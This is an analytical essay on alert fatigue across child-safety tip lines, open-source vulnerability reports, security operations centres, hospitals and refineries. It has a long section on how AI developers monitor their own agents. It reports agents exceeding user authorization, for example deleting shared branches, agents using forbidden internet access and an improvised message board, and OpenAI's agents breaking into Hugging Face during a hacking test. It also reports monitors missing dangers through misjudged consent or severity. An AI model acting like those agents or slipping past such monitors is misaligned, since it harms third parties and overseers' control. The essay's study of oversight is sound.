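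Together, these statements support the first two links. Junk tips take up officers' time, and officers who can't get through all their tips must be neglecting something. The same channel also carries urgent reports. Special agent Benjamin Zwiebel testified that the unit receives dozens a month about sextortion of New Mexico victims on Instagram, in which someone threatens to publish a child's nude pictures.

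Talley and Zwiebel both worked for the department that was suing Meta, so they had a reason to stress the burden. The judge heard Meta's side before accepting the testimony, but the findings include no count of tips or hours. They also don't define "junk," which could mean several different things to an officer.

NCMEC's complaints about 2025 cover both false alarms and reports with too little information. TikTok often sent false alarms, reporting material that had nothing to do with child abuse. Only 4 percent of reports from the dating app Grindr contained any information about location, so police could do little with them even when they were right. More than 90 percent of the reports from X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, were unusable until the company resent them with missing details about the user. A more accurate detector would reduce the false alarms but would not add the information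 missing from other reports.

### Meta's reply

Meta had answered many of these complaints before the judge issued his findings. In a letter to Grassley, Meta (2026) argued that it sends more reports than any other company because it looks harder for abuse. It listed more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024 and disputed who was to blame for some of the overload.

One dispute concerned less serious reports, such as those about sexual messages with no threat or attempt to meet. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC created a category for these so that they would reach the task forces as background information. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending these reports directly to investigators. It says fixing the error cut the number of reports reaching task forces, other than those about abuse images, by about 45 percent. If so, a large part of the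 excess came from a routing mistake that a better detector would not have prevented. But the figure is Meta's own, and Talley was still complaining four months after Meta found the error.

Meta also acknowledged a surge of duplicate reports in mid-2025, after it began scanning more of Instagram. NCMEC had said that duplicate and fragmented reports strained its resources. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) attributes about 3,900 duplicates to the fault that Meta repaired, or one in every 2,800 of Meta's reports that year. Either NCMEC's complaint covered much more than this fault, or duplicates were a small part of its workload.

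A classifier that estimates users' ages caused a harder problem. When it classifies someone who claims to be an adult as probably a child, Meta may report a sexual conversation that would otherwise look legal. Officers told Meta that its reports didn't explain the estimate well enough to persuade a judge, and that they lacked the staff to check on every supposed child in person. Meta rewrote the explanation and began including at least 30 messages from each conversation, in case the user had mentioned their age. The added messages give officers better evidence but also more to read. Since December 2025, Meta has also labeled reports in which the classifier's estimate is the only evidence that the user is a child.

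Meta's handling of suicidal messages shows the risk of asking for fewer alerts. Meta says NCMEC asked it to limit its suicide reports to the most urgent cases. NCMEC later complained that Meta had failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Nobody has shown that the narrower reporting caused those misses, and Meta says it alerts emergency services separately when it sees an imminent risk. But a stricter threshold is likely to lead to some additional misses, and in this case a single miss could mean a child's death.

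By August 2026, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports. Descriptions of the tip line in 2025 may therefore overstate the present burden, as may descriptions of curl's reports from that year.

### A million reports about training data

Amazon's AI division sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025 after scanning material from the public web that it was collecting to train AI models. After employees reviewed the reports, Amazon concluded that 99.6 percent were false positives and 4,376 were real. It withdrew the false ones and now has a person check each detection before reporting it.

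According to NCMEC, none of the 1.1 million reports contained enough information for the police to act on, because Amazon's systems had not kept details about where the material came from. There were about 250 wrong reports for every correct one, but the police could not have acted on the 4,376 correct reports even if there had been no false ones.

The number of false reports is also a poor measure of the time spent on them. An officer can dismiss a million reports from one sender at once when it is clear that none are usable, but a thousand plausible tips that each need a warrant could occupy a small unit for months. NCMEC's published complaints include the number of reports from Amazon but not the staff time spent on them.

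### Looking for the case that waited

No curl maintainer has identified a serious flaw that attackers exploited because the team was busy with worthless reports. The New Mexico findings on tips include no case of a child whom officers reached too late because they were working through junk. Such cases could easily exist without anyone knowing. An officer who never opens a tip doesn't learn what was in it, and if the police later learn of the child some other way, they may not connect the child to the tip.

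Task forces could look for these cases in records they probably already have. For every tip that eventually led them to a child in danger, they could compare the date it arrived with the date an officer first opened it, then check whether the wait was longer in weeks with more junk. They could learn even more from the correction of NCMEC's routing error. If it really removed almost half of one kind of report from investigators' queues, officers should have started opening the remaining tips sooner, much as Chicago's police should have answered other calls faster after the city switched off its gunshot sensors. Meta's letter gives the drop in reports but not how the task forces used any time they saved.

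## Records from AI developers that monitor their own systems

Police task forces could work out whether junk tips delay urgent ones, but they don't control the software that sends the tips. AI developers that monitor their own agents run those agents, decide what raises an alert and often employ the people who read the alerts. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough to test the first link in the claim, that wrong outputs take up attention, but much less about the other two links.

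### How a monitor passes cases to people

While an AI agent works, software records its instructions and actions, and often the reasoning it writes. A second AI model, called a monitor, reads this record and scores it for signs of trouble. Some monitors check each action before it runs and can block it, while others read whole sessions. The monitor escalates a very small share of cases to a person, who can stop the agent, investigate or dismiss the alert.

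Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a month, and 100 of those sessions include something seriously wrong. A monitor with a 1 percent false-positive rate would also escalate about 10,000 harmless sessions. Reviewing these false alarms at fifteen minutes each would take about 16 people working full time.

Instead of hiring 16 reviewers, the company can have another model check the monitor's alerts, or show people only the most severe cases. Both options save reviewers' attention but make it more likely that a real danger never reaches a person.

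### What users of Claude Code approve and reject

When Claude Code asks for permission, the user reviews the request. The 97 percent approval rate that Anthropic reported in August 2026 is higher than the 93 percent in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad actions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover similar users.

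A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9 percent of prompts. At that rate, most rejections by real users must have other reasons, such as a command that would waste time. Anthropic could distinguish careful approval from habit only by planting a command it knew to be dangerous, as it did in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

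Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single commands, which is plausible because a user may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan, most of them unrelated to safety, so the rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure the same kind of care.

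Many users no longer answer prompts at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. These settings save attention by removing the check, as do the exclusions that security analysts add to their detection rules.

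Anthropic offers some evidence on whether approval prompts take time from other work. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most of these prompts, users submit about 25 percent more code changes. The prompts may have been taking up their time, but the most active programmers may also have been the first to switch, and agents that run without interruption produce more code even if nobody was reading the prompts. The extra output was also ordinary programming, so it is weak evidence of whether the lost time would have prevented harm.

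The arrangement these approval rates describe is disappearing. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Fewer false alarms in exchange for more misses

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 52 real "overeager" actions. In the overeager actions, Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, for example by trying to delete branches of a shared project when asked to clean up old ones.

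| | False alarms on real traffic | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove alerts but not add them. It removes about 95 percent of the false alarms and about 11 percent of the correct alerts on overeager actions.

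Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about 93 of the dangerous actions and raise 85,000 false alarms. Both stages together would catch 83 and raise 4,000 false alarms. Adding the second stage would therefore prevent 81,000 false alarms but miss ten more dangerous actions. If each false alarm became a prompt that took a user ten seconds, the second stage would save users 225 hours, or about 22 hours for each additional miss.

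Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what users would do with the extra prompts. If they read every one, they would stop ten more dangerous actions. If they blocked only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 13 of the 93 that the first stage flagged, fewer than the 83 that the full system blocks by itself. Some misses therefore matter less than they appear to, because a tired reviewer would have let the same actions through.

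Adding the second stage also works better than making the first stage stricter would. If the first stage's judgments followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, making it strict enough to raise false alarms on only 0.4 percent of harmless actions would increase its misses from 6.6 percent to about 41 percent. With the second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, misses are 17 percent.

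The 17 percent figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The larger sample of artificial data thefts shows the same trade-off, with misses rising from 18 to 57 in 1,000.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who check every action carefully.

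A wrong block usually takes little of the user's attention, because the classifier sends the reason for the block to the agent, which tries another approach. But the number of blocks is a poor measure of the classifier's value. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10 percent of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a harmless session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong block, so false alarms could account for almost all of Gusto's figure.

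Anthropic's best evidence on harm comes from real sessions that its safety software flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded these sessions again and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Deleting rows from a company's live database would count as serious. This suggests people approve damaging actions in everyday work. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and the comparison leaves out sessions the software didn't flag. It also can't show whether people would have refused the damaging actions they approved if they had seen fewer prompts.

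### OpenAI's monitor for its own programmers

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes a monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, that reviewed the actions and written reasoning of coding agents used by OpenAI employees. It covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. Across tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

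If there were 20 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert in one of every 20,000. Even if every alert was wrong, its false-positive rate at that level can't have been much above 0.005 percent. At half an hour per alert, reviewing all 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. That doesn't seem like enough work to overwhelm a team, although less severe alerts may have taken more time.

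OpenAI did not publish what share of the moderate alerts were correct, how many hours reviewers spent on them, or how many dangerous sessions the monitor missed. It said the monitor caught everything employees had reported on their own, but employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hides its mistakes well may escape both them and the monitor. There were no top-level alerts, which could mean that no agent did anything terrible or that the monitor rated something terrible as moderate.

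### What happened to the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes several earlier warnings, which makes it a rare public record of how people at an AI company responded to correct alerts about their own agents.

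| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after agents' activity put an internal service out of action | Responders found a serious compromise, took the service offline and added restrictions, and tests resumed on July 7 |
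| July 11–13 | (break-in at Hugging Face) | |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

The report contains no evidence that alert fatigue, whether from false alarms or overload, caused the inaction. Responders investigated the June 27 alert, correctly identified the agents behind it and knew about the message board, but they underestimated what they had found.

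Gaps in monitoring explain part of the delay. OpenAI writes that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding by employees and much less on research work, which included the hacking tests. The 99.9 percent coverage announced in March applied only to coding traffic, so it didn't show whether these tests were monitored. Better coverage might have produced earlier and clearer warnings, but the gaps can't explain why people did so little with the warnings they had.

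Unclear responsibility seems to explain those decisions better. More than a month after an internal team saw the message board, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or understand its importance. One team knew in late May, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states more broadly that OpenAI knew. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond when agents misbehave and who can order a pause, which suggests that neither was clear before.

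Pressure to finish the tests may have contributed. Months before the break-in, two employees warned executives about weak security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release its models on time. Such pressure could lead a company to ignore a correct warning even if it had never received a false one.

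False alarms could still have played a part. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so on-call staff may have seen many similar alerts with innocent explanations and assumed this was another. That is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts its staff received or how many were false. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes the report for including essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell why the on-call staff let the test continue.

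### Thirty minutes to rule out a danger

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to research work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds to a page.

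In June, the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, an unresolved alert should stop the test, so reviewers running out of time would delay research instead of leaving a danger in place.

Each false alarm can now halt an experiment, so staff have a reason to dismiss alerts quickly or ask for a stricter threshold. If one person spent half an hour on each of twenty false alerts a day, that would take ten hours, and OpenAI expects to page more than one team. It has published no estimate of how often these alerts will be wrong.

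The rule also depends on what counts as a false alarm. On June 27, responders attributed the activity to a hacking test. If that explanation is enough to clear an alert, the same mistake could happen again within the 30 minutes.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its methods, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitor will handle something new. It also means little without a false-positive rate, as does the 89 percent figure for Anthropic's classifier.

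### Independent tests of AI judges

Researchers outside these companies have measured how well AI models judge records of coding agents' work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which an agent departed from what the programmer wanted and the programmer objected. The model flagged 29,896 episodes. When it then checked whether the evidence supported each one, it kept 16,118, or 53.9 percent.

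Two kinds of mistake were especially common in the first pass. Sometimes the model flagged behavior as wrong even though the programmer hadn't complained. Other times it attributed faults to the agent when the record left out the relevant files or actions. People reviewing an agent's work would waste time on both kinds of alert.

Two experts checked 200 of the episodes that remained after the second pass and judged 93 percent to be genuine. In a separate check of 30 sessions, annotators gave the system an average score of 1.77 out of 2 for finding all the valid episodes. These results support using a second model to clean up alerts before people see them, as Anthropic does.

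That success may not carry over to rare dangers. Tang and colleagues found almost as many genuine episodes as sessions, and most of them wasted programmers' effort or reduced their trust without doing irreversible damage. When problems are that common, even a mediocre detector can have a high positive predictive value. The programmers had also objected to every episode during the conversation, whereas a monitor at an AI company has to find problems that nobody has noticed.

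The model was worse at judging how serious an episode was. Its ratings of the damage matched the experts' agreed answer 64 percent of the time, although the two experts had agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time before discussing their differences. Errors in these ratings matter for any monitor that uses severity to decide which cases people see. OpenAI's monitor was also a version of GPT-5.4, and its most reassuring result, the absence of top-level alerts, depends on severity ratings. But it used different instructions and categories, so its error rate may differ.

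*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with three human annotators on 200 runs of coding agents in an artificial benchmark. The judges agreed closely with the annotators on concrete questions, such as whether an agent had read certain files or used too many computing resources. The judges had trouble deciding whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking everything it did through a long log. Human reviewers would most like help with long, ambiguous records of this kind.

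A less expensive method can catch more failures than a strong AI judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to find runs in which an agent claims success but has failed, using simulated customer-service tasks. When each method could flag 10 percent of the runs for human review, a simple statistical detector found 72 percent of these false successes, and the strongest AI judge found 13 percent. Picking runs at random would have found 10 percent. Half the runs the statistical detector flagged were false alarms.

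### What companies' own figures can show

AI developers have complete logs, so their counts of prompts, blocks and alerts are probably accurate. Some of their disclosures are also more believable because they are unflattering. For example, Anthropic published a 17 percent miss rate, and OpenAI admitted that staff had investigated a correct alert and let the test continue.

But a company also chooses what to count. OpenAI's 99.9 percent figure described the traffic it monitored best, and Anthropic left false alarms out of its tester study. Outsiders can rarely fill such gaps. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, but Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of that investigation even more alarming than its findings.

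The missing numbers would be fairly easy to collect. A company could record how long reviewers spend on each alert and whether the alert was correct, then check whether reviewers handle true alerts more slowly or less accurately in weeks with many false ones. This comparison would test the second link directly, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one.

Misses are harder to count. If a company checks 3,000 sessions that raised no alert and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such sessions is dangerous. But 20 million such sessions could still include up to 20,000 missed dangers.

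Developers can find out sooner what a classifier misses by planting known attacks. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work, then used some of them to improve its classifier. Apollo retested the classifier with other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both groups of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic did not report whether false alarms rose, so it is unclear how much more attention, if any, users will have to give them.

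## Estimates of the hours and money lost

Unlike AI developers' own records, estimates for volunteer programmers and security analysts do put a figure on the hours lost to false alarms, but they rarely show how much safety those hours would have bought. To work that out, a researcher needs the number of wrong alerts, the time each one takes, the best other use of that time, and the harm this use would have prevented:

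safety cost = wrong alerts × hours per alert × harm prevented by an hour of the best other use

The number of alerts and the hours spent on each show how much attention wrong outputs take up, which is the first link in the claim. Most published estimates leave out the harm each hour could have prevented, which depends on the second and third links, or substitute a wage for it. GreyNoise's *Spoiler Alert*, for example, averages a few reports by other security vendors and concludes that an analyst wastes 8.4 hours a week on false alarms. At an illustrative $60 an hour, that is about $26,000 a year. GreyNoise sells a service for reducing false alarms, and a customer could reasonably compare its price with that figure. But the figure would be the same whether the analyst would otherwise have caught a break-in or filled in timesheets, and it would be zero for an unpaid volunteer.

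Some hospital researchers value staff time by its results. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation, tested on data from a UCLA hospital, in which a care provider has time for only a few high-risk patients a day. The simulation estimates how many return visits to the emergency department the provider prevents, then subtracts the provider's wages from the money saved.

### Hours per real vulnerability

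The estimate that a security report takes two to eight hours to check comes from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation. He told Axios in March 2026 that reports become burdensome "if" they take that long. *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point*, in Open Source For You, reports that he stated the range as fact at KubeCon Europe the same year. Neither article describes a measurement behind the range, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

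At curl, three or four people check each security report, spending 1.5 to 12 hours on it in total. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) estimates that a low-impact report takes "hours to days".

The table combines Robinson's range with two confirmation rates, which are close to curl's in 2025 and in spring 2026.

| Share of reports confirmed | Reports per real vulnerability | Hours if each takes 2 | Hours if each takes 8 |
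|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 13 | 53 |

These hours include checking the real report but not fixing the flaw. At an illustrative $75 an hour, the checking needed to find one real vulnerability at the 5 percent rate would cost $3,000 to $12,000. That is at least six times the $500 that curl used to pay for a minor vulnerability.

At curl, the hours spent per real vulnerability fell by about two thirds between 2025 and spring 2026, if reports took equally long to check in both periods. But the number of unconfirmed reports rose from roughly 171 to 308 a year, so the total time spent on them would have risen from 340–1,370 hours a year to 620–2,460. Some of that time was useful, because a report that doesn't reveal a vulnerability may still describe an ordinary bug.

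Suppose maintainers lose 100 hours to worthless reports. At $75 an hour, the wage cost is always $7,500, but the harm to safety depends on what they would have done with the time instead. The figures below are invented.

| Other use of the 100 hours | Effect of losing them |
|---|---|
| Adding a feature | No loss of safety, and perhaps a gain, since new code can contain new flaws |
| Fixing known vulnerabilities, at 20 hours each | Five fixes arrive late |
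| Searching neglected code, which turns up one serious flaw per 200 hours | Half a serious flaw stays hidden, on average |

A late fix does harm only if somebody exploits the flaw in the meantime. If the five fixes are each two weeks late, and attackers have a 1 percent chance per week of exploiting each flaw, the delay causes 0.1 successful attacks on average. During curl's month without vulnerability reports, the maintainers worked on features, attended to neglected code and rested, so assuming that every lost hour would have gone to the most protective task would overstate the harm. Counting hours can also understate the harm. In Chicago, gunshot alerts took up about half a percent of officers' time, but officers took 13 percent longer to reach other emergencies.

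### What "99% false positives" means

The best-known figure about security analysts appears in the title of a study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), *99% False Positives*. It is one person's estimate, from a lead analyst at a British security company who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The study did not measure the rate.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers and interviewed 21 at seven centers, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Their estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely; one reported 1 in 100 and another 50 in 200.

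The researchers concluded that the 99 percent were mostly what one interviewee called benign triggers, or correct matches with an innocent explanation. One analyst had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analyst couldn't turn the rule off because it might catch a real attack.

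A more sensitive detector won't remove such alarms, because the software would need to know what the customer sells. The distinction may also explain why *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false will report far fewer false positives from the same alerts.

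The percentage also depends on whether people count raw alerts or only the cases that reach an analyst. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found 115 million alerts in four years of logs from one operations center. People could have read only a small fraction of them.

Alahmadi's study is good evidence that checking alerts is tedious and common. It is weaker evidence of how much time analysts lose, and managers helped choose the participants. Only two of the survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the study mostly describes older software.

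### Surveys paid for by companies that sell the remedy

Larger surveys estimate how many alerts analysts never get to. Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* and Davison's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) report on two surveys by Prophet Security, which sells AI software for investigating alerts. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) covers a survey that the security company Crogl commissioned from the Ponemon Institute, and Techzine covers one by Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting attacks.

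| Sponsor | People surveyed | Share of alerts not investigated or addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 282 | about 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | 28% |
| Crogl, 2026 | 649 | 63% |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 63% |

All three sponsors benefit if customers believe that people can't keep up. Prophet Security calls its 2026 survey vendor-neutral, and an outside firm, ViB, conducted it, but Prophet still had a reason to publicize the most alarming answers. According to Davison's headline, more alerts are being ignored, but the share in Prophet's surveys fell from about 40 to 28 percent. That fall may not be real, because the two surveys questioned different people.

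Prophet's numbers are also hard to combine. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), respondents put the average investigation at 75 minutes, and the median organization receives about 100 alerts a day. Investigating 72 percent of those alerts at that pace would take 90 hours a day, the full-time work of about 11 people. The mean is close to 1,000 alerts a day, which would require more than 110 people. Analysts probably dismiss most alerts quickly and spend 75 minutes only on those that need a full investigation. Multiplying the number of alerts by the average investigation time would therefore greatly exaggerate the hours lost.

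In the 2026 survey, 60 percent of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a material security incident. The broad definition included anything that created "measurable business risk", and one such alert was enough for a yes. An organization that receives 100 alerts a day and skips 28 percent of them skips about 10,000 a year, so even if every respondent was right, the chance that any one skipped alert mattered could be tiny. The answers don't show whether false alarms had used up the analysts' time, or whether an investigation would have stopped the incident.

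In a well-known 2013 case, attackers stole credit card data from customers of the retailer Target. Target's new detection software raised an alarm, and staff in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been skeptical of the alarm.

A few survey answers give some idea of what analysts would do if they spent less time on alerts. Vectra's respondents put important tasks aside at least two days a week to manage alerts. In Prophet's 2026 survey, organizations that regularly searched for hidden attackers found malicious activity their tools had missed "nearly half the time". If that is accurate, searching is a valuable use of an analyst's day, but estimating how much safety is lost to handling alerts would require the number of attacks found per hour.

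Surveys can also make false alarms seem more dominant than they are. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the software company Filigran asked 168 security leaders at a trade fair in June 2026 what wasted most of their teams' time. False positives and low-priority alerts were the most common answer, but only 26 percent gave it.

Writers sometimes repeat sponsors' figures without saying where they came from. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites Vectra's 2023 figures of 4,484 alerts a day, 83 percent of them false, as background facts, without mentioning that they came from a vendor's survey.

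### How many false alarms one true finding is worth

Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whom to test for cancer. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a way to judge a test without assigning a value to every outcome. They start from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment or further tests. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer has a threshold of 10 percent. That doctor accepts up to nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

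With t for the threshold probability and n for the number of patients, the value of a test is

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of a test that detects 40 percent of serious cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of other men. If 100 of 1,000 men have a serious cancer, the test finds 40 of them and raises 90 false alarms. At a threshold of 10 percent, its net benefit is

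0.040 − 0.090 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.030

The test is therefore worth as much as finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy on all 1,000 men would have a net benefit of zero at this threshold, because the harm of 900 needless biopsies would equal the benefit of finding 100 cancers. At a threshold of 5 percent, the net benefit would be 0.035 for the test and 0.053 for doing a biopsy on everyone, so a doctor with that threshold should skip the test. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so people who disagree about the harm of a false alarm can each find the net benefit at their own threshold.

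*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that net benefit is above zero exactly when the positive predictive value is higher than the threshold probability. The same rule works for vulnerability reports. If dismissing a false report takes five hours and a real one is worth 50 hours of the maintainers' time beyond the time spent checking it, the team breaks even at ten false reports for each real one, a threshold of about 9 percent. Checking would be worthwhile if 15 percent of reports were confirmed, but not if only 5 percent were.

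Ignoring every report is also risky. Robinson warns that senders who get no answer may make their findings public. Somebody still has to decide whether a real report is worth 50 hours, which requires knowing what else the maintainers could do with that time.

### When reviewers have no time to spare

The standard formula assumes that someone acts on every alert and that each false alarm does the same amount of harm. Both assumptions fail when reviewers are at capacity. In the cancer example, 130 men test positive. If the clinic can do only 65 biopsies and chooses the men at random, it finds 20 cancers and does 45 needless biopsies. The net benefit halves, from 30 cancers per 1,000 men to 15. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) use the term "realized net benefit" for the amount achievable under such a limit, and illustrate it with a hospital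 that has three intensive-care beds.

Even the smaller figure leaves out the patients who would otherwise have had those appointments. If the clinic could have filled all 65 appointments with men referred after a scan, 40 percent of whom have a serious cancer, it would have found 26 cancers and done 39 needless biopsies, for a net benefit of 21.7. The new test is therefore worse by 6.7 cancers per 1,000 men tested, although the standard formula puts its benefit at 30.

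To include this loss, the formula needs one more term:

net benefit at capacity = realized net benefit − λ × (checks used ÷ n)

Here λ is the net benefit of using one check for the displaced work, which is a third of a cancer per biopsy. It works like the deduction for each check in the example of 10,000 agent actions. It applies to true positives too, because they also take up appointments. Vickers and Elkin's original method has a similar deduction, called test harm, for the risk or trouble of the test itself. Test harm is fixed per patient, but λ is zero on days when appointments would go unused and rises as the clinic fills up.

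In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) used patient records from eight New York hospitals to estimate such losses for sepsis alerts. They simulated a physician assistant who covers 200 patients but can check only 10 to 100 per shift, so false alerts can use up checks that patients with sepsis need. When the software flagged a fixed 20 or 40 percent of patients regardless of this capacity, the physician assistant reached up to 40 percent fewer sepsis cases in time than with the best alert threshold. Making up that difference would require about two thirds more checking capacity.

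This estimate covers more than wages because it also counts the sick patients who wait. It relies on a clinician's estimate that an alert raises the chance of a check from 10 to 60 percent, and it counts late treatment but not deaths. Chan and colleagues also found that when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with a slightly worse overall accuracy score led to as many as 22.8 percent more sepsis cases being found, because it performed better at the strict thresholds a busy assistant needs.

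## Whether oversight rules budget for reviewers' attention

Chan and colleagues could calculate the best sepsis threshold because they knew how many patients the physician assistant could check in a shift. Most rules on human oversight don't require anyone to find out how many cases a reviewer can check. A rule that accounted for limited attention would cap the alerts each reviewer receives, require enough reviewers, or specify what happens when they can't keep up. Guidance for refineries and chemical plants has included numerical caps since 1999. Such rules can't prove the first two links in the claim, but the reasons for the caps show how much attention their writers thought an alarm takes.

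### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so a vessel kept filling with liquid that could not drain out. Hours later, a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The explosion injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage.

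The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that in the last 11 minutes two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system gave 87 percent of its alarms high priority, so the label was little help in choosing among them. HSE also criticized the operators' training for long emergencies and their screens, which did not help them understand what was happening.

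Many of these alarms were probably correct, since a disturbance in one part of a refinery causes real faults in others. Milford Haven is therefore evidence that too many alarms of any kind can overwhelm people. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, because the operators would still have had a false reading from the valve.

### One alarm every ten minutes

In 1999 a British trade body, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), published alarm limits in its guide EEMUA 191. The current edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) lists the original ratings, which apply to one operator's console. EEMUA left gaps between the rated ranges.

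| EEMUA's rating | Average per ten minutes in normal operation | Alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or manageable | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 10 |
| Over-demanding or hard to cope with | 5 to 10 | 20 to 100 |
| Unacceptable or excessive | More than 10 | More than 100 |

Even if the Milford Haven operators had split their alarms evenly, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes. EEMUA expected operators to stop using the alarm system if they received more than 100 in that time.

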